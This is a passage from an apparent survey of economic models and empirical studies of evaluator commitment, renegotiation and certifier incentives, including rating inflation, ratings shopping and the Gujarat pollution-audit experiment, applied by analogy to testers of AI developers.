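An evaluator keeps much of the advantage of a binding demand if it can return only after a long delay, but almost none if it can return next week. Having more strong developers helps less than one might expect. If 94 percent are strong and the discount factor is 0.99, the evaluator makes five demands above 4, starting at 4.29. Its average gain is about 4.19, compared with 9.4 from a single binding demand. For any given share of strong developers, the number of rounds stays bounded as the discount factor approaches 1, so the first demand approaches the floor of 4.

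The result depends on the evaluator preferring to approve a weak developer at 4 rather than not at all. If approval at 4 would do more harm than good, the evaluator has no reason to lower its demand after a refusal. It would want to approve only strong developers, all of which would accept 10, so it could keep its demand at 10. Coasian dynamics are therefore a danger mainly for evaluators that prefer a weak audit to none.

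The comparison with prices also leaves out the risk that people outside the negotiation may bear when an evaluator relaxes a safety standard. When a seller cuts its price, the buyer gains what the seller loses.

Even for prices, the result has exceptions. It is strongest when every possible buyer values the good at clearly more than it costs the seller. Li notes that Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1989 that, without such a gap, a seller's reputation can support a wide range of payoffs.

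### Long-term agreements that can be reopened

Many auditees need approval repeatedly and may sign an agreement that covers several rounds. Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole found in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* that if the parties can renegotiate such an agreement, the best one is closely related to the outcome when a durable-good seller cannot commit to its prices.

A signed agreement protects an auditee from higher demands, much as owning a durable good protects a buyer from later price rises. The evaluator can still offer better terms to auditees that have not signed, and their refusal gives it a reason to do so.

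To keep a strict demand in place, the evaluator must therefore avoid learning too much from a refusal. Suppose that 94 of 100 developers are strong, that each needs approval in two successive years, and that nobody discounts the future. The evaluator offers a two-year agreement at a standard of 10. If all 94 strong developers signed, the evaluator would know that the other six were weak, and it would offer them a standard of 4 in the second year. Any strong developer could then gain 6 by holding out for a year, so they would not all sign.

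Suppose instead that 90 strong developers sign, while the other four strong developers and the six weak ones hold out. In the second year, the evaluator would gain 40 either by asking each holdout for 10, which only the four strong ones would accept, or by asking each for 4, which all ten would accept. It is therefore willing to keep its demand at 10, and strong developers gain nothing by holding out.

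The evaluator gains 1,840 over the two years by identifying 90 strong developers in the first year and the other four in the second. It would gain 1,880 if it could commit to demanding 10 throughout, but only 1,340 if it separated all the types in the first year by letting every strong developer keep the 6 it could get by holding out. The evaluator can maintain its demand in the second year because there is no third year. If it had frequent chances to make another offer, its demand would fall back toward 4, as in the earlier example.

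Mathias Dewatripont's 1989 paper on labour contracts and Laffont and Tirole's 1990 paper on procurement both found that long-term contracts open to renegotiation release information gradually. In an example from Dewatripont and Maskin, an insurer shares a firm's risk, and the contract uses a wasteful term, inefficiently low employment, to sort the types and deter false claims. The firm's first-period employment reveals its circumstances, so the two sides would drop the term in the second period. A firm that expects this is no longer deterred from making false claims.

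Evans and Reiche (2014), in *Contract Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation*, show how agents can keep their reports ambiguous. In their model, the principal sees which contract the agent has chosen from a menu and may then offer a new menu. The agent responds by randomising over reports at or below its true type. In one example, types run from 2 to 3, and an agent of type 2.5 reports 2 half the time and a value between 2 and 2.5 otherwise. Because a low report may come from a higher type, the principal is content to offer the original menu again.

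### What an answer reveals, and who may act on it

Whether demands rise or fall depends partly on what the evaluator can infer from an acceptance or a refusal. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (Banchio and Yang, 2021) models both outcomes. A seller offers a buyer one item in each of two periods. The seller raises the price after a purchase, which suggests that the buyer values the items highly, and lowers it after a refusal.

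If the buyer's valuation can change between periods, a seller with full commitment would instead reward the first purchase with a discount. Without commitment, the seller cannot credibly promise this, because it will want to raise the price once the buyer has accepted. Banchio and Yang prove that, under a standard restriction on what the seller may infer from unexpected choices, a seller without commitment earns no more than it would by posting both prices in advance. An evaluator might similarly want to promise a lighter second test to developers that pass a hard first one, but then want to give them a harder test once they have passed.

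The inference is weaker if the auditee's type changes. Banchio and Yang cite John Kennan's 2001 finding that the ratchet effect weakens when a buyer's valuation is persistent but not permanent, so the seller does learn something. In Banchio and Yang's own model, the seller can learn but earns no extra revenue from it. A developer that replaces its system between visits might likewise reveal more about the current system, because the auditor could infer less from the result about the next one.

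The outcome also depends on who may change the terms. Suppose the strong and weak developers from the earlier example, again with 60 percent strong, need a new approval in each of three years, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the evaluator alone sets the terms every year, a strong developer that reveals itself will face a standard of 10 from then on, instead of the 4 it would face if it passed for weak.

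In the second year, being taken for weak is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 to a strong developer, so it will reveal itself only if the standard is 4.6 or less. In the first year, being taken for weak would be worth 5.4 + 4.86 = 10.26, which is more than the developer could gain from approval that year even with no standard. The evaluator therefore can't separate the types in the first year, and its best option is to set a standard of 4 for everyone. In a longer programme, it would do this in every year but the last two.

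Suppose the evaluator offers a three-year agreement that neither side can change without the other's consent. Strong developers would sign at a standard of about 6.2, which leaves them as well off as refusing in the first year and accepting a standard of 4 in each of the next two.

| Year | Evaluator sets new terms alone | Changes need consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 for everyone | 6.2 for strong developers, while weak ones refuse |
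| 2 | 4.6 for strong developers, while weak ones refuse | 6.2 for strong developers, 4 for weak ones |
| 3 | 10 for strong developers, 4 for weak ones | 6.2 for strong developers, 4 for weak ones |

An evaluator that can change the terms alone starts at the floor because strong developers are afraid to reveal themselves, and it raises its demands near the end. An evaluator that needs consent can start higher because strong developers know that it cannot use their acceptance against them, but it then lowers its demand for those that refused. In this example, where the developers are the same in both cases, the evaluator's discounted gain is slightly larger when it needs consent, at 12.8 per developer compared with 12.6.

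## 1999 to 2018: certifiers paid by those they certify

In the models so far, evaluators want to catch bad auditees, and their standards fall because they cannot commit to staying strict. But many evaluators are businesses that sell certificates to the auditees they examine. Such a certifier may set a low standard from the start because it brings in the most money, and may never have a reason to change it.

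### Selling a certificate that reveals almost nothing

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier without competitors. Each seller knows the quality of its good, but buyers don't. The certifier first announces a fee and a disclosure rule, which specifies what it will publish for each quality it might find. Each seller then decides whether to pay the fee, and buyers can see which sellers did. The certifier learns the exact quality of every good it examines. It has full commitment, meaning that it always publishes what its rule prescribes and nothing more. Buyers then pay what they expect each good to be worth.

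Suppose that quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, that a good is worth nothing to its seller, and that examining it costs the certifier nothing. If the certifier publishes exact quality for a fee of *F*, only sellers with fairly good products will pay. Let *x* be the quality at which a seller is indifferent. Uncertified goods then have an average quality of *x*/2, so

*x* − *F* = *x*/2, which gives *x* = 2*F*.

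At a fee of *F*, the certifier earns *F*(1 − 2*F*) per seller in the market. This reaches its maximum of 0.125 at a fee of 0.25, when half the sellers pay.

Now suppose the certifier charges 0.5 and publishes only that a seller has paid. If every seller pays, buyers learn nothing about quality from the certificate and pay the average value of 0.5. If buyers would presume the worst of a seller that refused, they would offer it nothing, so no seller gains by refusing. The certifier earns 0.5, which is four times what it earned from exact grades and equals the entire value of the goods.

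Without a certifier, the sellers would have sold the same goods for 0.5 and kept the money. Instead, the certifier takes all of it without giving buyers any information. Quesada and Peyrache, in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, note that a certifier in this setting can't increase the total surplus when buyers are risk neutral.

The certifier does have a reason to set a pass mark if some goods are not worth selling. Suppose each good is worth 0.2 to its owner. With no pass mark, a certified good sells for 0.5, so the certifier can charge 0.3 and all sellers pay. With a pass mark of 0.2, a certified good sells for 0.6, so the certifier can charge 0.4. Only 80 percent of sellers pass, but revenue rises from 0.30 to 0.32. A pass mark of 0.4 would allow a fee of 0.5, but only 60 percent of sellers would pass, and revenue would fall to 0.30. The most profitable standard is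 therefore the lowest one that keeps out goods not worth selling, and the certifier reveals nothing about how far a good exceeds it.

### What the result depends on

The certifier earns revenue because buyers are suspicious of sellers who refuse certification. If buyers in the first example drew no conclusion from a refusal, an uncertified good would sell for 0.5, and no seller would pay for a certificate. That outcome is also stable. Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues (2020) point out in *How to Sell Hard Information* that suspicion also requires the seller to know something buyers don't. If the seller in Lizzeri's model knew no more than the buyers, a refusal would reveal nothing, and the certifier would have no revenue.

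Buyers who can't see whether a test took place may become suspicious again, because the seller may have hidden a bad result. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) gives the example of a landowner who doesn't know whether her plot is stable enough to build on. The land is worth 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, and everyone thinks there is a 75 percent chance that it is stable. If buyers expect no report, they will pay 0.75 without one. By secretly buying a report and showing it only if it is good, the owner gains 0.25 three times out of four, or about 0.19 on average. An engineer can therefore be sure of a sale by charging less than that. By splitting the evidence into separate reports on sinkholes and soil compaction, the engineer can be sure of earning about 0.25. As the number of reports grows, the most profitable tests come to reveal the asset's exact value, so even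 a certifier that cares only about money can have reason to be precise.

The certifier's vagueness in Lizzeri's example also depends on the flat fee. A certifier that could charge by grade would publish exact quality. It would charge almost 0.9 for a grade of 0.9 and almost 0.1 for a grade of 0.1, again earning about 0.5 on average. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, prove that restricting a certifier to flat fees makes the market less transparent but doesn't change the certifier's maximum profit or which goods are sold.

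After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, regulators argued that fees tied to the outcome encouraged credit rating agencies to give borrowers better ratings than they deserved. A 2008 agreement between the agencies and Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, called for fixed fees paid in advance. Pollrich and Strausz's result suggests that flat fees, while removing one reason to inflate ratings, may give agencies a reason to make ratings vaguer. This does not contradict the regulators' argument, because Pollrich and Strausz assume an honest certifier.

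Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Sellers that pay 0.5 for an uninformative certificate keep nothing, however good their products are. A rival could offer exact grades for a fee of 0.1, and by the formula above, every seller with quality above 0.2 would buy one. Other certifiers could then undercut the rival, and as the fee approached zero, nearly every seller would get an exact grade.

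### When a coarse grade informs better

A certifier may also withhold detail for the buyers' benefit. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014; final version 2018) assumes a certifier that wants only to inform the public and can't force sellers to apply. Each application takes a fixed amount of the seller's time and trouble. If the certifier publishes exact grades, middling sellers stay away because their grades wouldn't justify the effort. A broad "pass" groups them with better sellers, so more of them apply, and buyers learn something about sellers who would otherwise have stayed out.

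The table uses their formulas with an application cost of 0.4 and quality again equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The error is the average squared difference between a good's quality and the buyers' estimate of it.

| Grading scheme | Sellers that apply | Buyers' error |
|---|---|---|
| No certificates | None | 0.083 |
| Exact grades | Above 0.8 | 0.043 |
| Pass-fail, pass mark 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.021 |
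| "Pass" from 0.4 to 0.8, exact grades above 0.8 | Above 0.4 | 0.011 |

Pass-fail does better than exact grades here because applying is expensive. If applying cost less than about 0.31, exact grades would leave buyers with a smaller error than pass-fail, though the mixed scheme would still beat both. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that some coarse scheme always improves on exact grades when applying is voluntary and costly. If high quality is rare and the cost is high enough, simple pass-fail is the best scheme.

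This defence of coarse grades does not apply where the law requires auditees to take part. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries, and only five used exact grades or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels they found gave fine or exact grades. In the United States, for example, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. Harbaugh and Rasmusen caution that governments may be more likely to mandate labels where quality is easy to measure, which could produce the same pattern.

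A pass-fail rule can also maximise what consumers gain when sellers choose the quality of their products. Haghpanah and colleagues credit Andriy Zapechelnyuk with a 2020 result that gives conditions under which this holds.

A pass mark can leave buyers better off than exact grades, even though it reveals less and the seller only just meets it. Suppose that making a good of quality *q* costs the seller *q*²/2, and that buyers pay half of what they expect the good to be worth. With exact grades, the seller earns most by choosing a quality of 0.5, and the buyer gains 0.25. With a pass mark of 0.9, and buyers who presume that a failed good is worthless, the seller earns 0.45 − 0.405 = 0.045 by just passing and nothing by failing. The seller therefore chooses a quality of 0.9, and the buyer gains 0.45. With a pass mark of 0.3, the seller would choose a quality of only 0.3.

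A certifier that sets the rules for its own profit may not choose the pass mark that is best for buyers. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that a certifier gives sellers more reason to provide quality, but that quality is still lower than it would be if buyers could see it for themselves.

### Bribes and shopping around

Once a certifier has announced its rule, it may be tempted to take bribes for false certificates. Roland Strausz analysed this problem, called capture, in 2005. A certifier that takes a bribe risks losing future business if buyers find out, so it stays honest only if its future profits exceed the bribe. Strausz concluded that honest certification may require high fees and tends to favour a single large certifier.

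Coarse grades can help here by making a false certificate less valuable. Pollrich (2015) makes this argument in a chapter of *Essays in Microeconomics* based on work with Lilo Wagner. Suppose a certifier examines one good a year, with quality equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and buyers discover the true quality after they buy. If the certifier publishes exact quality, the seller of a worthless good would pay up to 10 for the top grade. If it publishes only whether quality is above 5, a false pass raises the price from 2.5 to 7.5, so the largest bribe is 5.

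With a discount factor of 0.9, a profit of 1 a year from next year onward is worth 9 today. The certifier would give that up for a bribe of 10 but not for a bribe of 5. It would still refuse a bribe of 5 if the coarser certificate brought in only 0.6 a year, because its future profits would be worth 5.4. If a competitor then reduced its profit to 0.5 a year, its future profits would be worth only 4.5, and it would take the bribe. Pollrich warns that banning coarse certificates could make a market fail if its certifiers earn little from their reputations. A certifier that published nothing about quality, as in Lizzeri's first example, could not be bribed because it would have no better rating to sell.

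Auditees can also get better results without bribery through ratings shopping, in which they approach several evaluators and use only the most favourable verdict. In the earlier example, a safe system passes the test 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one 30 percent of the time. Suppose that a developer may go to as many as three independent testers and hide any failures. An unsafe system then gets at least one pass 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 percent of the time. If 60 percent of systems are safe, a published pass should raise a reader's confidence that a system is safe to only about 70 percent, compared with 82 percent when there is one tester. The certificate is much less informative even though every tester applies the same standard as before. Shopping also puts pressure on testers, since those that fail clients lose business to those that don't.

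### A field experiment on who chooses the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting industrial plants must submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator to test an alternative. The sample covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private audit firms. In each region, the researchers selected half the plants at random for a package of four changes:

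- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how accurate these back-checks showed its readings to be.

The researchers also sent the agency to a random sample of the other plants. Auditors there had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 percent of audits, and many of these readings were just inside it. True emissions were typically above the limit, so the auditors had produced this bunching, though it could look like plants doing the minimum.

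Audit prices were further evidence, since plants that chose their own auditors reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper set of measurements would cost at most plants. Under the rules, auditors needed a new licence every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement, so it checked them only as a formality.

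Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, a drop of 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the choice of auditors alone does not explain the improvement. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which face the harshest penalties. The legal limit did not change, so the gains came from enforcing the existing standard.

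Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Random assignment removed a plant's power to replace an auditor who gave it a bad report. An AI developer would have the same power over a tester it chose and paid. Back-checks made false readings easier to detect, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose if caught. Evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that linking pay to accuracy in the second year brought a further improvement.

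### Competition among testers

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State. Most such facilities also repair cars, so a garage that passes a customer's car may earn years of further business. Garages with more competitors nearby had higher pass rates, with each additional competitor up to the sixth adding a smaller increase. New garages were the most likely to respond to competition with leniency, and garages whose customers seldom left were less likely to do so.

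Bennett and colleagues did not assign competitors at random, so other differences between neighbourhoods could partly explain their findings. But competition had a larger effect on cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, and differences in the cars' condition are unlikely to explain that. Garages also tended to lose the customers they failed, especially when competitors were nearby.

A stricter pass mark may achieve little when certifiers are paid by those they certify. *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, studied a state that tightened its vehicle emissions limits. As soon as the new limits took effect, more than half the vehicles they should have put at risk of failing still passed. Owners would have needed time to repair their cars, so the sudden improvement suggests that inspectors adjusted the results.

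Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that ratings from the long-dominant agencies, Moody's and S&P, rose as competition from a third agency, Fitch, grew. Their ratings also became less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting default. The loss of predictive power suggests that the ratings had become less informative, whereas a rise in ratings alone could have meant that borrowers had become safer.

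But Fitch did not enter markets at random, so changes in the industries where it grew could also explain the pattern. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the evidence for corporate bonds and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence that competition lowers standards is therefore weaker for credit ratings than for car inspections.

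Duflo and colleagues cite separate evidence that payment matters. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

These findings are consistent with Lizzeri's result that competition can lead to full disclosure. In his model, sellers want to convince buyers who will pay more for quality, so a certifier can attract the best sellers by offering credible proof. A driver with a dirty car wants only a document that satisfies the law, so a garage attracts that driver by offering an easy pass. Competition is likely to improve certificates when auditees profit from proving their quality and certifiers can't lie, and to weaken them when auditees need only a pass and nobody checks the certifiers.

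### How a detailed evaluation becomes one bit

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and routers. A vendor chooses and pays an accredited laboratory, which examines the product, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. More than thirty countries recognise the resulting certificate. An evaluation can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

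*SoK* (Patel, 2026) describes how little of what the laboratory learns reaches a buyer. The vendor writes the Security Target, a document that defines which parts of the product the laboratory will examine, so a product can earn a certificate even if its most-used features were left out. Even the included parts are not all tested equally thoroughly. For example, a laboratory can easily test how a device responds to incoming connections, but it may struggle to make the device start outgoing ones, so it tends to test those less. The laboratory also knows how far it searched for vulnerabilities and which settings it tested, but the certificate shows only whether the product passed.

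A certificate also covers only one version of the product. When the vendor releases a security patch, customers must either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with a known flaw.

The United States part of the system has moved further toward a single standard. It used to grade evaluations by level of assurance, but now judges every product in a category against the same requirements, "no more and no less" in Patel's words.

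Patel worked as an evaluator at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and he makes no claim about how common these problems are. He does not think anyone is hiding the information to deceive buyers. Some of it is in the Security Target and certification report, which are public. The laboratory's full technical report, which records the evidence behind each verdict, goes to the national body and is not published.

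## 2017 to 2019: the best scheme that nobody will want to rewrite

An evaluator that cannot promise to leave its terms alone can still choose terms that both sides will want to keep. Limiting itself to such terms leaves the evaluator worse off, because both sides would often later agree to soften the strictest terms. How much worse off depends on whether auditees all want the same thing from an evaluation and on when the parties can reopen the terms.

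### Which changes count

Whether the parties will renegotiate a contract depends on both its terms and the evaluator's beliefs. An evaluator that thinks a system is unsafe may be content with a narrow licence, but it will gladly widen the licence if it learns that the system is safe. Definitions of renegotiation-proofness therefore apply to a pair, the current terms and the evaluator's belief. In 2013, Neeman and Pavlov proposed a very strict definition, under which a pair is renegotiation-proof only if no change of any kind would benefit both sides.

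Gretschko and Wambach consider this too strict, because a proposed change might not last either. In their earlier example of a seller with no costs who asks 0.5, a buyer who expects further price cuts may also refuse 0.25, so the lower offer may not be an improvement.

Their solution is to judge all the possible outcomes together, using an idea that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in 1944. An outcome is a contract together with the evaluator's belief once the auditee has chosen it. A set of outcomes is stable if it has two properties:

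- Starting from an outcome in the set, the evaluator cannot gain by moving to other outcomes in the set that the auditee would accept.
- Starting from any outcome outside the set, the parties can move to outcomes in the set without either of them losing.

Everyone expects outcomes in the set to be final, so each type simply picks the contract it likes best.

In the seller's case, one stable set contains every possible sale and a single outcome without a sale, in which the seller believes that the buyer's valuation is below 0.5. A refusal at 0.5 leads to that outcome. If the seller then offered 0.25 and some buyers accepted, the seller would infer that those who refused had even lower valuations. The set contains no outcome without a sale in which the seller holds that belief, so the parties would move on to a sale at a price of 0. Buyers can foresee this, so none would pay 0.25. The seller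 gains nothing from a sale at 0, so the price stays at 0.5.

This conclusion depends on what the parties expect. Another stable set contains only sales, and if the parties expect that one, the seller gets nothing. Gretschko and Wambach let the principal choose the stable set it likes best, so their results show the most an evaluator without commitment can achieve. When every buyer values the good at more than it costs, only sales are stable, and the usual Coasian result returns whatever the parties expect.

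### When auditees want different things

Strulovici instead models every round of the negotiation. His contracts have two dimensions, such as price and quality, and how the auditee values one relative to the other depends on its type.

Suppose developers pay an evaluator for a test, and their customers value rigour. A test of rigour *r* costs the evaluator *r*²/2. Half the developers are keen and gain 1.5 from each unit of rigour, while the other half are reluctant and gain 1. The evaluator and developer together gain most from a rigour of 1.5 if the developer is keen and 1 if the developer is reluctant.

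An evaluator that can commit to a scheme would charge 2 for a rigour of 1.5, and 0.5 for a rigour of 0.5. A keen developer gains 0.25 from either test, so it is willing to take the more rigorous one. The evaluator gives reluctant developers a weaker test than they would pay for, because making that test more rigorous would tempt keen developers to take it instead of their own.

That reason disappears once a developer has chosen the weak test and so revealed that it is reluctant. Raising the rigour from 0.5 to 1 is worth 0.5 to the developer and costs the evaluator 0.375, so they have 0.125 to share. A keen developer that foresees this upgrade will pretend to be reluctant. If the evaluator charges 0.5 for the upgrade, the keen developer pays 1 in total for a rigour of 1 and gains 0.5 instead of 0.25.

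In each round of Strulovici's protocol, the agent chooses between the new offers and its last contract. An outside event may then end the negotiation, with the same probability in every round, and if it does, the chosen contract takes effect. If this probability is 1, the first offer is also the last, which amounts to full commitment. If it is close to 0, the parties can almost always make another change.

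Strulovici proves that as the probability of an interruption approaches 0, every equilibrium approaches the same outcome. In that outcome, the two types choose different contracts, and each contract is efficient, meaning that no change could benefit both parties. In the example, the less keen type gains nothing from the negotiation, and the keener type gains as much as it would by taking the other type's contract.

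| | Reluctant developers | Keen developers | Evaluator's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator can commit | Rigour 0.5, fee 0.5 | Rigour 1.5, fee 2 | 0.625 |
| Frequent renegotiation | Rigour 1, fee 1 | Rigour 1.5, fee 1.75 | 0.5625 |

Renegotiation lowers the evaluator's profit here, but it makes the test for reluctant developers more rigorous. The final contracts don't depend on how many developers the evaluator thinks are keen. When two thirds of developers are keen, an evaluator that can commit would offer reluctant ones no test, while one that renegotiates frequently would test them at a rigour of 1.

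The proof relies on the principal being able to stop trying to extract more from the keener type. In any round, the evaluator in the example could offer the two efficient contracts, and both types would accept. It will hold out for more only if the extra fees from keen developers outweigh the risk that an interruption leaves someone with an inefficient test. When interruptions are rare, a keen developer loses almost nothing by waiting one more round, so the evaluator would have to hold out for many rounds to get a noticeably higher fee, and over that many rounds an interruption becomes a serious risk. As more keen developers accept, the evaluator also has fewer left to charge. It therefore stops holding out almost immediately, as keen developers expect.

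The evaluator never raises the reluctant developer's test all the way to the efficient rigour of 1, though. Keeping it at 0.9 wastes only 0.005, but it cuts 0.05 from what a keen developer could gain by taking that test. This is why, in Strulovici's analysis, the contracts come ever closer to full efficiency without reaching it in a finite number of rounds.

Frequent renegotiation may be hard to see from outside, since the first offers are already close to the final ones. Strulovici warns that a lack of renegotiation doesn't show that the parties can't renegotiate. By the same reasoning, an audit agreement that nobody has ever reopened may have the terms it does because the parties could have reopened it.

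The result also requires that the parties not know which round will be the last. If they knew there were exactly ten rounds, the principal could make no offers until the tenth, when it would make its full-commitment offer. A launch date that nobody can move might help an evaluator in the same way.

### Broad bands

Strulovici's model has only two types. Gretschko and Wambach's stability approach gives the same answer for any number of separate types, but a different one when types vary continuously. The principal's best stable scheme then pools neighbouring types and offers each pool a single contract.

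They illustrate this with the same cost of *r*²/2 and types spread evenly between 1 and 2. To see why a pool can last, suppose that an evaluator tests a whole group of developers at a rigour of 1 for a fee of 1, which leaves it a profit of 0.5 on each. It could instead offer every developer its own efficient test. A developer of type *θ* would then get a rigour of *θ*, and the highest fees that keep each type from taking another's test are

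*θ*²/2 + 1/2.

The test costs *θ*²/2, so the evaluator again earns 0.5 on every developer and has no reason to break up the pool.

With only two types, 1 and 1.5, the evaluator does gain by breaking up the pool. It can charge the keen developer 1.75 for a rigour of 1.5 and earn 0.625 from that developer instead of 0.5. It can charge this much because there are no intermediate types that the higher fee would push toward a weaker test.

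In the best stable scheme, every type in a pool gets the test that is efficient for the pool's lowest type. Solving Gretschko and Wambach's example gives a first pool of types from 1 to about 1.63, tested at a rigour of 1, and a second from about 1.63 to about 1.87, tested at a rigour of about 1.63. The pools get narrower toward the top, and there is no last one because the evaluator could always profit by splitting a last pool.

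The principal earns about 0.577, compared with 0.667 if it could commit and 0.5 if it gave every type its efficient contract. Pooling therefore preserves nearly half the benefit of commitment. The evaluator also sets the rigour in each band to suit the most reluctant developer in it. This is a kind of minimum standard, but the average rigour is higher than under commitment, at about 1.27 compared with 1.

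Gretschko and Wambach suggest that the same logic may help explain why employers use pay grades and buyers sort their suppliers into a few categories. In an earlier version, *Contract Design with Limited Commitment*, they take no position on whether separate or continuous types are more realistic, but they say the choice needs care when the principal cannot commit. For audits, a prediction of full disclosure may therefore rest on an assumption about types that nobody can check.

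Pools can also survive with just two types if the evaluator cares about the type itself. In all the examples with fees, the evaluator cares only about the contract. Gretschko and Wambach's 2017 paper *Contract (Re-)Negotiation with Private and Common Values* compares that case with two in which the type matters directly to the evaluator.

In one of these cases, education is easier for able workers and raises their productivity more. The worker and the employer then agree that able workers should have more of it, and only efficient contracts that separate the types are renegotiation-proof. In the other, insurance is worth less to low-risk customers but also costs less to provide to them. The customers who want the most cover are the ones the insurer least wants to cover, and inefficient contracts with full or partial pooling can survive. A safety audit resembles the insurance case if the developers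 that most want a light test are the ones for whom it is most dangerous.

### When every auditee wants the same thing

Many auditees have no particular preference for rigour. Developers of both safe and unsafe systems may want the widest licence they can get. An evaluator can't separate them by offering different combinations of rigour and price, and if it had no other information, every developer would pick the option with the widest licence.

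Silva (2019), in *Renegotiation-proof mechanism design with imperfect type verification*, shows what the evaluator can do if it also has a noisy test. In his model, every type wants the largest possible reward, but the evaluator wants to give larger rewards to higher types, who are more likely to produce a good test result. Before the result is known, the agent chooses from a menu in which each option specifies one reward for a good result and another for a bad one. Higher types are more confident of a good result, so they are more willing to choose an option whose reward depends on it.

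In plea bargaining, a defendant can confess and accept a moderate punishment, or go to trial and risk a heavier one if the evidence is incriminating. Innocent and guilty defendants dislike punishment equally, but the evidence is more likely to incriminate a guilty one.

Suppose half of all developers have safe systems and half have unsafe ones. A licence can have any breadth from 0 to 1, and the evaluator would like to give 1 to a safe developer and 0 to an unsafe one. Its loss is the squared difference between the breadth it grants and the breadth it would like to grant. A safe system passes the test 75 percent of the time and an unsafe one 25 percent.

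If the evaluator relies on the test alone, it grants the probability that the system is safe, which is 0.75 after a pass and 0.25 after a fail. Its average loss is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

With commitment, it can do better by offering a choice. A developer that admits its system is unsafe gets a licence of 0.3 whatever the test finds. A developer that claims its system is safe gets 0.9 if it passes and 0.1 if it fails. An unsafe developer that makes this claim expects

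0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3,

so it has no reason to lie. A safe developer expects 0.7 and makes the claim. The average loss is 0.09 for unsafe developers and 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.21 for safe ones, or 0.15 overall.

This scheme stops working if the parties can renegotiate after the test. Under it, only safe developers claim to be safe, so the evaluator knows that any who failed were unlucky. It would like to raise their licences from 0.1 to 1, and they would agree. An unsafe developer that foresees this will claim to be safe as well.

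Since every developer wants a wider licence whatever its type, renegotiation after the test can only raise a reward. A promised reward is therefore secure as long as the evaluator doesn't want to raise it. Silva turns this into a definition. A scheme is renegotiation-proof if, for every option *m* on the menu and each test result *s*,

*d*(*m*, *s*) ≥ *γ*(*m*, *s*),

where *d*(*m*, *s*) is the reward that the scheme promises and *γ*(*m*, *s*) is the reward that the evaluator would choose after learning both *m* and *s*. The second quantity depends on who chooses each option, so the evaluator has to plan what it will learn as well as what it will pay.

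### Why high types pool

The condition applies to every option, but Silva proves that in the best scheme it restricts only the top option, which pays the most after a good result and the least after a bad one. In the example, the top option is claiming to be safe.

To see why, take any other option that some developers choose. It must pay more after a fail than the top option does, because otherwise nobody would give up the top option's larger reward after a pass. Silva shows that the evaluator loses nothing by using only options that pay at least as much after a pass as after a fail. The other option therefore pays more than the top option's reward for failing, whether the developer passes or fails.

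If the top option satisfies the condition, its reward for failing is already at least what the evaluator would choose for developers that claimed the most and then failed. Developers that choose lower options have lower types, so the evaluator would want to give them even less, even if they pass. The lower options therefore already give more than the evaluator would choose, so it would not want to raise them.

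The evaluator won't want to raise the lower rewards however much it learns from who chooses them, so it has no reason to obscure what those choices reveal, but it does have to obscure what choosing the top option reveals. If only the very best types chose the top option, the evaluator would want to reward them generously even after a bad result, and every other type would then want to choose it too.

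Silva finds that when there are many types, at least one best scheme has a threshold. Every type above the threshold chooses the top option, every type below it reports truthfully, and the type at the threshold may do either. In one of his examples, a government compensates hurricane victims according to the damage they report. Its scheme would give the same package to every claim above a cap.

An audit scheme built this way would show exactly how weak a low-rated system was, but it would give the strongest systems the same top rating even when their quality was quite different.

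### What the restriction costs

With two types, the evaluator has to let some unsafe developers claim to be safe. If a fraction *k* of them do so, the evaluator will want to grant a claimant 3/(3 + *k*) after a pass and 1/(1 + 3*k*) after a fail. In the best scheme, it promises exactly these amounts. It must then grant developers who confess enough that an unsafe developer is indifferent between confessing and claiming to be safe.

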